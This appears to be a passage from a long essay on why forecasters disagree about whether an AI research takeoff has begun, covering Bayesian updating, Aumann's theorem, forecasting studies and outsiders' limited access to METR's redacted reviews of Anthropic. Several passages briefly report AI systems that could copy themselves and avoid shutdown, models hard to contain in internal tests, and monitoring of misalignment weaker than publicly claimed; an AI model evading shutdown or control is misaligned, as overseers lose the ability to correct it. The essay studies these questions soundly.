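The self-sustaining test looks different, because its threshold comes from the mathematics. But very little changes on the day f passes 1. In the model used earlier, the pace of progress g itself rises at a proportional rate of

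λ·n − β·(1−f)·g

where λ, β and n have the same meanings as before. At f = 1 the second term vanishes, and the pace is still rising because the company is still hiring and buying chips. Take λ, β and n all equal to 1, which means staff and chips together growing about 2.7-fold a year, and suppose that progress is already at twice its old pace. With f at 0.9 the pace is on course to double again in about ten months, and with f at 1.1 in about seven. The first system will level off and the second will run away, but METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's pace is much too wide to tell one from the other.

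Observers may be able to date the start of a takeoff only long afterwards. Economists have the same problem with national growth. On one definition, a country has had a growth acceleration only if its growth in output per person rose by at least two percentage points and stayed higher for at least eight years. Economists therefore cannot identify an acceleration in its first year, though they may later decide that it began then. Christiano's criterion involves a similar delay. If the world economy started growing at 19% a year tomorrow, it would not complete its first four-year doubling until late 2030.

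Mowshowitz concludes that recursive self-improvement does not start at one exact moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest. By then, people are increasingly out of the loop, and observers should expect the acceleration to continue for what would once have been many years' worth of progress. This definition is sensible, but it includes a forecast, so two people who agree about everything that has happened so far can disagree about whether the process has begun because one of them expects the acceleration to stop.

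### What is left without the word

In his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to find out whether a dispute is only about words. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, they were arguing only about the word. Chalmers takes an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the far side. People who argue over whether the man went "round" the squirrel agree about how both the man and the squirrel moved.

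Part of the argument about Altman's announcement is over the word "singularity." Brian Jackson replied that OpenAI could still shut its agent down. If the word is set aside, his reply does not conflict with anything Altman said, since Altman did not say that the agents were beyond the company's control.

Using the same word can also hide a disagreement. Naam and Cunningham's team both deny that AI progress already sustains itself, so if "takeoff" meant a runaway, both would say it has not begun. But Naam's estimate implies that AI will eventually speed up progress by at most a quarter, while the team's estimate implies that AI will more than double the pace of progress. In a larger example, Cotra notes that many people who worry little about catastrophic risk now say, like those who worry a great deal, that human-level AI is a few years away. She suspects that those with the shortest forecasts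 often mean a milder kind of AI, and that the real disagreement is about how fast such systems would transform the physical world. Asking both groups how many years of progress in batteries or robotics they expect in the 2030s would reveal this disagreement.

Mowshowitz similarly breaks up the question of how much time is left. The time could run until a system with certain abilities exists, AI affects the physical world, AI has taken over AI research, human decisions can no longer change the outcome, AI systems are visibly in charge, or everyone is dead. People who debate "timelines" without specifying an endpoint may be giving compatible answers to different questions.

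Dean Ball, a policy writer, discussed what to call recursive self-improvement in a post that Mowshowitz covered in November. Ball's February essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), does not give a date for the start of takeoff. It describes companies automating large fractions of their research and engineering, and predicts that within a year or two each company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of it AI. Later evidence can support or contradict these claims. *Monday AI Radar 12* told its readers that the intelligence explosion had begun when it introduced the essay to them.

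Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree when they stop using the word. Kokotajlo thinks it likely that within about three years AI will make ten years' worth of progress in six months, on roughly fixed chips and data. Erdil thinks this unlikely. Some of the disagreement could still be about wording if Kokotajlo would count an acceleration that used new chips or new data, which Erdil's description excludes.

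Their forecasts for 2027 avoid that problem. If AI systems play games and fold laundry as well as Erdil expects at the end of that year, but top human experts still outperform them in many kinds of office work, Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence will have been wrong, whatever anyone calls the events of 2026. If AI systems outperform the top experts at nearly everything, Erdil will have been wrong. Both can accept every row of the table, because they disagree mainly about what happens next.

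## Different priors and how evidence moves them

Erdil and Kokotajlo could agree about everything that has happened so far, reason correctly from it, and still give very different odds of an explosion, because they started with different priors. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence.

### Bayes' rule and a gap that grows

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because the claim has one chance of being true for every 19 chances of being false. The rule is

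new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that some piece of evidence is three times as likely if a takeoff has begun as if it has not. A sceptic who starts at 5% moves from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 3 to 19, or about 14%. Someone who starts at 50% moves from even odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Both have multiplied their odds by three and neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 61. More evidence of the same strength eventually closes it:

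| Independent pieces of evidence | Starts at 5% | Starts at 50% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| 1 | 14% | 75% | 61 |
| 2 | 32% | 90% | 58 |
| 3 | 59% | 96% | 38 |
| 4 | 81% | 99% | 18 |
| 5 | 93% | 99.6% | 7 |

The two people's odds differ by a factor of 19 in every row. That makes a large difference in percentage points in the middle of the scale and almost none near 100%. The sceptic passes 90% only with the fifth piece of evidence, so an argument about takeoff could easily get worse when good evidence first starts to arrive, with each side thinking that the other is ignoring it.

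The multiplication only works if each piece of evidence adds something new. Five articles about METR's report count as one piece of evidence, plus any new analysis they contain. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts rely partly on the same report, so a reader who updated on the report and then again on the forecasts would count much of the same evidence twice.

### Readers who move in opposite directions

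In that example both readers agreed about what the evidence meant. Now suppose two readers both start at 30% and hear a laboratory announce that its research is running away. The first thinks the laboratory would be twice as likely to announce this if it were true as if it were false, and ends near 46%. The second thinks it would be half as likely, and ends near 18%.

Psychologists long treated this kind of divergence as a sign of irrationality. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued in a 2014 paper, *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, that perfect users of Bayes' rule can behave the same way. It can happen when the evidence depends on some further fact as well as on the claim, and people disagree about that further fact. In the case of the announcement, the further fact could be what kind of laboratory made it. A candid laboratory mostly announces a takeoff when it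 has one. A promotional laboratory announces one when it needs investors, and keeps quiet when it has something worth hiding. The probabilities of an announcement might then be these:

| | Takeoff has begun | Takeoff has not begun |
|---|---|---|
| Candid laboratory | 80% | 20% |
| Promotional laboratory | 20% | 80% |

Both readers can accept every number in this table. If the first is 78% sure that the laboratory is candid, the announcement has a 67% chance of coming if there is a takeoff and a 33% chance if there isn't, which gives the likelihood ratio of two. If the second is 78% sure that it is promotional, the ratio is a half. Nothing about takeoff itself divides them, only their opinion of the laboratory. (Whether AI companies do gain from exaggerating is a separate question, and their incentives point both ways.)

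More often, readers agree on which way the evidence points and differ on how strong it is. In July 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, discussed one such case in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. The case was METR's graph of time horizons, which had doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. The graph covers cleanly specified software tasks, and AI companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill. If writing code is most of what holds back AI research, the graph is strong evidence that automation is near. Wiblin points out that coding is only part of the job, and a shrinking part as AI takes it over, while the messier parts could lag by many years. Someone who gives that possibility a lot of weight should update much less on the graph. Even people who agree that the graph matters can get very different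 dates from it, because they disagree about whether the trend should bend upwards. Lifland and colleagues gave this as a reason to look for other ways to set their August forecasts.

### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they have the same prior, both update by Bayes' rule, and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge between them. This holds even if they have seen entirely different evidence, so the theorem seems to support the hope that people who start from different places and know different things could agree by talking it through. But common knowledge is a demanding condition. Each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

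A version of Aumann's example shows why the last condition matters. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Anna and Ben how likely it is to be the 1 or the 4. Anna has learned only whether the card is in the lower or upper pair, and Ben only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Anna knows that it is the 1 or the 2 and answers one half. Ben has ruled out only the 4 and answers one third. Each could have worked out the other's answer in advance, and they still disagree.

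But now that they have answered aloud, everyone can tell from Ben's answer that the card is not the 4. If Anna's card were in the upper pair, she would now know that it was the 3, and her answer would fall to zero. When she repeats "one half" instead, Ben learns that the card is not the 3 either and changes his own answer to one half. They now agree, though they have told each other only their probabilities.

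METR could freely publish its report's highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. The theorem implies that a reader who shared METR's prior, and was sure that METR reasoned well, should adopt those conclusions without seeing the evidence. Few readers do, and it is fairly clear which of the theorem's assumptions fail.

The assumption that most obviously fails is the shared prior. Ziv Hellman later proved that people with nearly the same prior end up with nearly the same probabilities, so small differences matter little, but 5% and 50% are far apart. Forecasters publish their probabilities, but these are not quite common knowledge because they often refer to different events. What one person calls a "takeoff", another may call a useful coding tool. Each side would also have to be certain that the other was using Bayes' rule, but many people on both sides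 suspect the other of wishful thinking, fear or salesmanship. The reasoning can be hard to follow even within one group, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's are significantly uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

### Unlimited evidence of uncertain meaning

A more modest hope is that people will eventually agree, once there is enough evidence to outweigh their priors, as in the table of five pieces of evidence. A well-known result supports this. Suppose the world is in one of two states, takeoff or no takeoff, and a monthly report shows whether AI progress is above its old trend. If everyone is certain what share of reports would be above trend in each state, then an unlimited run of reports reveals the state, and everyone who initially gave the truth some chance ends up believing it.

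*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people may still disagree after unlimited evidence if they start out slightly unsure what share of reports would point to a takeoff, both when one has begun and when it hasn't. After an unlimited run of reports, they all know the exact share, but they can still disagree about what it means. Each person updates their odds by a single likelihood ratio, which is how probable they thought that share was in a takeoff divided by how probable they thought it was without one. Once they know the share, further reports don't change their odds.

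Whether evidence brings two people to agree can depend on how likely they think large errors in their expectations are. Suppose both expect about 70% of reports to be above trend in a takeoff and about 30% otherwise, and the true share turns out to be 60%. That is 10 points from one expectation and 30 points from the other. If they think their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a share of 60% is about nine million times as probable in a takeoff, which is enough to overwhelm any ordinary prior. But if they think the probability of an error is inversely proportional to the square of its size, an error three times as large is nine times less probable, so the likelihood ratio is only 9. Someone who gave a takeoff a 5% chance ends at 32%, and someone who gave it 50% ends at 90%. More reports won't move either of them if the share stays at 60%. Nor will becoming surer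 of their expectations, because shrinking all the errors in proportion leaves this ratio at 9, whereas it would send the bell curve's ratio towards infinity.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for every version of the standard setting, some vanishingly small amount of doubt about the evidence will leave people in permanent disagreement. Whether a particular kind of doubt does this depends on how likely it makes large errors. Bell curves and other thin-tailed distributions make large errors almost impossible, so people still eventually agree. Fat-tailed distributions do not preserve eventual agreement, and each person can be almost sure that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

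Fat tails describe a sensible habit of doubting the source of evidence when the evidence is extreme. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites is close to proof, but residue in every building in the country would make a sensible person suspect the instrument. Similarly, the more extreme the task lengths that AI benchmarks imply, the more a doubter like Naam will distrust the benchmarks.

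An earlier version of the work, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), went further. It proved that when people are unsure what signals mean, there are always some pairs of priors for which seeing the same sequence of evidence is certain to increase their disagreement. Its example is the argument over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, in which people who believed it did presumably dismissed inspectors' contrary reports as biased.

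These results concern an unlimited series of signals about something that stays fixed. With AI, observers have only a few reports, and the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research may itself change from year to year. Scarce evidence and different priors explain most of the present disagreement, even without fat tails. A less famous result in the 2016 paper may be more relevant to the next few years. When doubt about the signals is small, people's beliefs come very close together for long periods in the middle of the series, because the early evidence is coarse and they interpret it the same way. Their beliefs diverge again only when the finer details start to matter. So even if most observers agree in 2027 that a takeoff has begun, they might later disagree about how far it will go.

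### Tests on forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied whether people who disagree about AI converge when they discuss it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics". The concerned participants were experts who thought AI quite likely to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting many kinds of events. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

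Both groups' estimates hardly moved. The concerned group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun giving AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than to the discussion.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about what would follow from powerful AI and how fast. In both groups, the median forecast was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Misunderstanding was not the main cause, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Sceptics tended to start from the observation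 that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see demonstrations.

The study was about catastrophe, and organizers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so it does not measure how opinion about takeoff will change. Its most useful part for understanding takeoff is the search for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Economic effects over the next few years, and progress in many AI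 capabilities, were not strong cruxes, which suggests that the next benchmark may not settle the argument.

Bayes' rule helps explain why the effect is so small. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% has odds of about 1 to 830. Six independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the sceptic is wrong, would raise the sceptic's probability to just under 50%.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a second study from the Forecasting Research Institute, examined whether one camp had earned more trust. By the time of the study, 38 of the 172 questions in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, which had 169 participants, had known answers. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain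 experts 24.6%.

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. All four were close to being one question, whether AI would progress faster than most people expected, so a combined ratio of 2 or 4 in the experts' favour is much more defensible than the 65 or so an onlooker would get by multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on new climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields leaned towards rapid change in their own field, which was nearer the truth for AI and further from it for hydrogen. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

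The institute also found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-run questions and their views on long-run risk. This fits with an observation by Epoch AI about forecasts for 2025. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, but someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting slow progress. If two people make the same predictions for next year and differ only about 2035, next year's results cannot favor either view.

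A more recent forecast also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on a panel surveyed in late 2025 expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, although the set was so small that this meant solving five problems. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030, so some forecasters already expected rapid progress even though the median was too low.

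### Who moved after METR's report

METR's November report came closest so far to being a single piece of strong evidence that reached everyone at once. The group whose forecasts moved most visibly already expected powerful AI soon. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, which moves even Kokotajlo's median about a year earlier. This matches the table at the start of this section, where the first strong piece of evidence moves the person in the middle of the scale by 25 points and the sceptic by 9.

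According to Mowshowitz, Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although his 2025 interviews had done much to spread doubts about AI's ability to do significant jobs. Mowshowitz seems to have been among the least surprised. His complaint that many of the people who changed their minds should have done so months earlier fits Bayes' rule, which implies that evidence someone was already almost sure of seeing can hardly change their mind. Readers who had discounted the companies' claims therefore had much more to learn from METR than readers who had believed them.

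Davidson argues that even a doubter who accepts that progress became faster has to raise their estimate of at least one link in the feedback loop, unless other inputs, such as hiring or experiment chips, also sped up considerably.

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed its findings. Less than three weeks after the report came out, his *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argued that people, himself included, had updated too quickly. His first reason was that most people with long forecasts doubt that an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, since data from other fields may be hard to collect. METR's report has no bearing on that step, so its likelihood ratio is much closer to 1 for superintelligence than for faster AI research.

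Tadepalli also came to doubt the size of the speed-up he had accepted. He calculates that if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the company would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models, and he doubts that the researchers would agree. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the best models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. OpenAI's question measured the gain over an earlier model that was itself useful, whereas Anthropic's staff were estimating the whole effect of AI, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.3 and 7.

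Google DeepMind's recovery is his last piece of contrary evidence. If better internal models kept Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, DeepMind, whose internal models were weaker, should not have closed the gap in public models within six months, as it did. He calls the recent updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and describes people who posted that METR's results made them feel physically ill.

### Stubbornness and equally informed peers

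Honest differences in priors don't explain all of this disagreement. Almost any pattern of belief can pass as rational if people have enough freedom to choose their priors and their interpretation of the evidence. For example, someone who refuses to learn can always say that the benchmarks are flawed.

Bayes' rule does offer a test of how people respond to evidence. Suppose the sceptic at 5% is waiting for a result that has a 60% chance of appearing in a takeoff and a 20% chance otherwise, again a likelihood ratio of three. The sceptic should expect the result with a probability of 22%. If it appears, the sceptic moves to 14%, and if it doesn't, to 2.6%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two beliefs average exactly 5%. The same holds for any evidence, so people who reason well cannot expect, on balance, to move in a particular direction. Observers fail the test if they would become more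 confident when the result favours their view but not less confident when it doesn't, or if they would call the result meaningless only after seeing it.

Forecasters of AI have a mixed record, and their errors on benchmarks have mostly been underestimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra says she predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for the model before it, and her forecasts felt "much too conservative". The measurement was very noisy, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Still, someone who is surprised in the same direction every few months should change how they forecast as well as the latest number. The surprises are weaker evidence than they look, though, if they all come from one underlying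 mistake. Opinion has also swung the other way. Wiblin recalls how gloomy people were about AI agents in October 2025, two months before the mood reversed.

Some of the disagreement is probably stubbornness on both sides, and a result from the adversarial collaboration may show how it works. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think there is probably a good reason for this, which is that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only when something important has happened. But if everyone waits for their peers to go first, a whole group can keep its view long after its members would have changed their minds on their own.

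Many philosophers think people should also give weight to the opinions of those who disagree with them. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates $43 per person while the other calculates $45. Neither has a special reason to trust their own answer, so both should become much less confident in it. On the "equal weight" view, two equally informed and capable people should give each other's opinion as much weight as their own. If one of them put the probability of a takeoff at 15% and the other at 55%, both would end up at about a third.

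The institute's accuracy results lend this some support. If short-run accuracy favours neither camp's view of the long run, neither can easily claim that the other is worse at forecasting. Critics of equal weight reply that the evidence still matters. If one friend added the bill correctly and the other didn't, splitting the difference discards a right answer. They could also ask who counts as a peer, since a person who thinks theoretical arguments are worthless will not regard someone who relies on them as an equal.

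The arithmetic of a bill is also easier to recheck than a worldview. When Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree, each can see most of the other's argument and has already taken some account of it. The equal-weight view seems right that disagreement should lower confidence, but it is less helpful for finding the answer. People on either side who have talked seriously with capable opponents should probably be less sure than they were, which would rule out probabilities near zero or one on a question like this. A sceptic need not adopt the average of a self-selected panel, though, and if everyone published only the average, readers could no longer tell which evidence each person had seen.

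### Evidence that would bring people together

Observers would agree sooner if the evidence pointed against a takeoff. After three results that are each three times as likely without a takeoff as with one, the person who began at 50% is below 4% and the one who began at 5% is near zero. It would take six equally strong results in favour of a takeoff to bring them as close together near 100%. A year in which progress visibly slowed, despite better AI and plenty of money, would therefore bring observers together faster than a year of further acceleration.

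The best evidence that a takeoff has begun would be events that people on both sides consider nearly impossible without one. AI progress that kept accelerating with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips would qualify. AI systems that ran a long research programme without people and produced a better model would come close. For sceptics like Tadepalli, the decisive evidence would come from outside AI research, from systems that learn unfamiliar jobs quickly and without huge amounts of data from each field. Higher scores on a capabilities index would not convince doubters, because they can always attribute the gains to the index itself.

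A second way to reach agreement is to settle the other facts that affect how the evidence should be read. The two readers of the laboratory's announcement, who ended at 46% and 18%, would agree if they learned whether the laboratory was candid or promotional. Both would be at 63% if it was candid and at 10% if it was promotional. Audits and outside checks can settle such facts even when they reveal nothing new about AI. Evidence from several kinds of measurement that are unlikely to fail for the same reason also helps, because it makes a faulty instrument a less plausible reason to dismiss the results.

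People could also say in advance how particular evidence would change their minds. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a small pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI research would accelerate, and how that would affect society, if particular pieces of hypothetical evidence appeared. Forecasters who have written down what a result would mean find it harder to explain that result away. Before November, few people had said publicly how a twofold speed-up at one company would change their minds, so readers of the report had to interpret the finding after seeing it.

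## Unequal access to developers' internal data

People with different priors would find it easier to agree if they all saw the same evidence. But the most direct evidence about the pace of AI research is inside a few companies, which largely decide who else sees it.

### Who sees what

Employees see the most, since they use new models before outsiders do and some work on the training runs. Outside evaluators see what a company agrees to show them. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. In the autumn Anthropic showed METR much more about its research, but METR worked from scores and records without running the unreleased models. Access varies even within METR. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report when she argued that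 Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Governments can test some models before release, but these tests show what a finished model can do and little about how quickly the company built it or how much AI helped build it. The public mostly sees what the companies choose to publish. Chan and Huamani point out that information about the technology and its risks has come mainly from the AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

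### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much information can fail to reach outsiders. It has a public version and a fuller private one, which METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa reports METR's findings from the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" was a more informative description than "less than two".

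The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is as consistent with a speed-up of 1.2 as with one of 1.97, so someone who already doubted that AI was helping much could take it as confirmation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) was firmer still, telling investors that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast, without mentioning that the company thought it might be. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's own policy starts to require stronger safety measures at roughly that speed-up.

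Much the same thing happened in another part of the document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In both cases the public text was more reassuring than the private version, but two cases from one document don't prove that this is always so.

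The report was also out of date when it appeared, since it covered events only up to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier. The report did include an unreleased system, Model 2, which by his account scored 62.8% on a measure of how well a model can substitute for researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

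### What Anthropic redacted

METR's November assessment drew on much better evidence, but readers saw little of it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. These terms were better than those for the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, when Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

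Under the better terms, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

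Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

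That is a reasonable concern, especially for people who fear a takeoff. An overall estimate of algorithmic progress would less obviously help a rival without the methods behind it, although knowing that a certain pace is achievable may be useful. But the best evidence about why research is speeding up comes close to explaining how to speed it up. In the spring, METR reported on whether agents might go rogue and said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Most of the best evidence about the pace of research, however, was not made public. If that pattern holds, the public evidence for a takeoff will be weaker than the private evidence when one is actually happening.

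METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Readers can examine the benchmark trend for themselves, and several have refitted it, but they can't check METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticized these anyway, but if an evaluator raises no complaint in a later report, readers won't be able to tell whether it was satisfied or protecting its access.

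### The trend with and without unreleased models

METR was able to publish the effect of adding unreleased models to the trend. They raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9 from about 1.7, a figure that Mowshowitz traces to Anthropic's own documentation for a model in its small Haiku family. A speed-up of 1.7 is already large, so the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, overstated the case when he concluded that the acceleration is visible only with the internal models included. The unreleased models mattered more for the shape of the trend, because they made a single jump at Mythos Preview a less plausible explanation.

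If a company always releases a model three months after its staff start using it, the public trend is the internal trend shifted three months later. Outsiders then measure the right pace but learn of any change three months late. The same delay leaves a larger gap when progress is faster. At Anthropic's old pace of about 15 index points a year, the public trend would be about 4 points behind the internal one, and at the recent pace of about 29, about 7 points behind.

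If the delay is growing, outsiders also underestimate the pace of progress. For example, if it lengthens from two months to four over a year, public models cover only ten months of internal progress that year and gain about 24 points instead of 29. A company that had sped up by a factor of 1.9 would appear to have sped up by a factor of 1.6.

The delay before public release may well grow. Axios reported on November 24 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said new safety requirements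 could slow its releases.

"Far more powerful" is employees' judgement, which is hard to compare with a trend line. METR's access ended on October 29, so it could not have seen anything that arrived later. But if companies start to hold back their best models, the public trend could flatten while the internal one keeps climbing, and people who track only released models would conclude that the acceleration had ended.

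Outsiders also lack the data to explain the changes they see. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tried to work out why Mythos Preview was so much better than its predecessors. A likely explanation was that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case progress might soon slow again. The paper could not confirm this without reliable figures for the computing power behind recent models. METR had those figures and could say with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, a finding that remained public after redaction.

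### How insiders get it wrong

Access to internal data does not guarantee that insiders know whether a takeoff has begun. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR reported six months later. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

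METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, but for reasons from outside the survey. Its own tests showed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

Workers can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. In METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

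Participants in METR's 2025 study thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when they were working at about 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of roughly 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, the twelvefold speed-up they reported in October would really be eightfold, which is still enormous. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same factor, and a large speed-up is probably harder to judge than a small one.

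METR repeated its 2025 trial with newer tools and described the new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result ruled out no effect. METR warned that these figures were unreliable and probably understated the speedup. Many programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and these were likely to be the ones where AI helped most. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison. METR no longer regards the 2025 result as current, though some people still cite it as proof that AI slows programmers down.

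Another difficulty is that a figure like "four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that claim by Anthropic's staff strictly, to mean that the company would be just as happy without AI if every technical employee could somehow do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thought it very unlikely that the models were worth that much. An engineer who answered "4x" may have meant only that some coding tasks took a quarter of the time. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, set the staff's reports against METR's finding that engineers overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic cautions that its own count of code, an eightfold rise in lines per engineer, almost certainly overstates the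 gain in productivity.

### Ways to widen access

Sending evaluators inside AI companies has the best record of any remedy so far. It produced the most informative public evidence about acceleration, and Anthropic has since announced terms that give independent evaluators more access than Jurkovic and colleagues had. But the company still chooses whom to invite and can turn down requests, and it dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its computing power. Evaluators need the skills that AI companies hire for, so conflicts of interest like the job offer that METR disclosed will probably recur. Evaluation is also slow compared with the progress it measures. Eleven weeks of access covered one company, and METR's data were already a week old when it published, in a field where a model generation may soon take only a few months.

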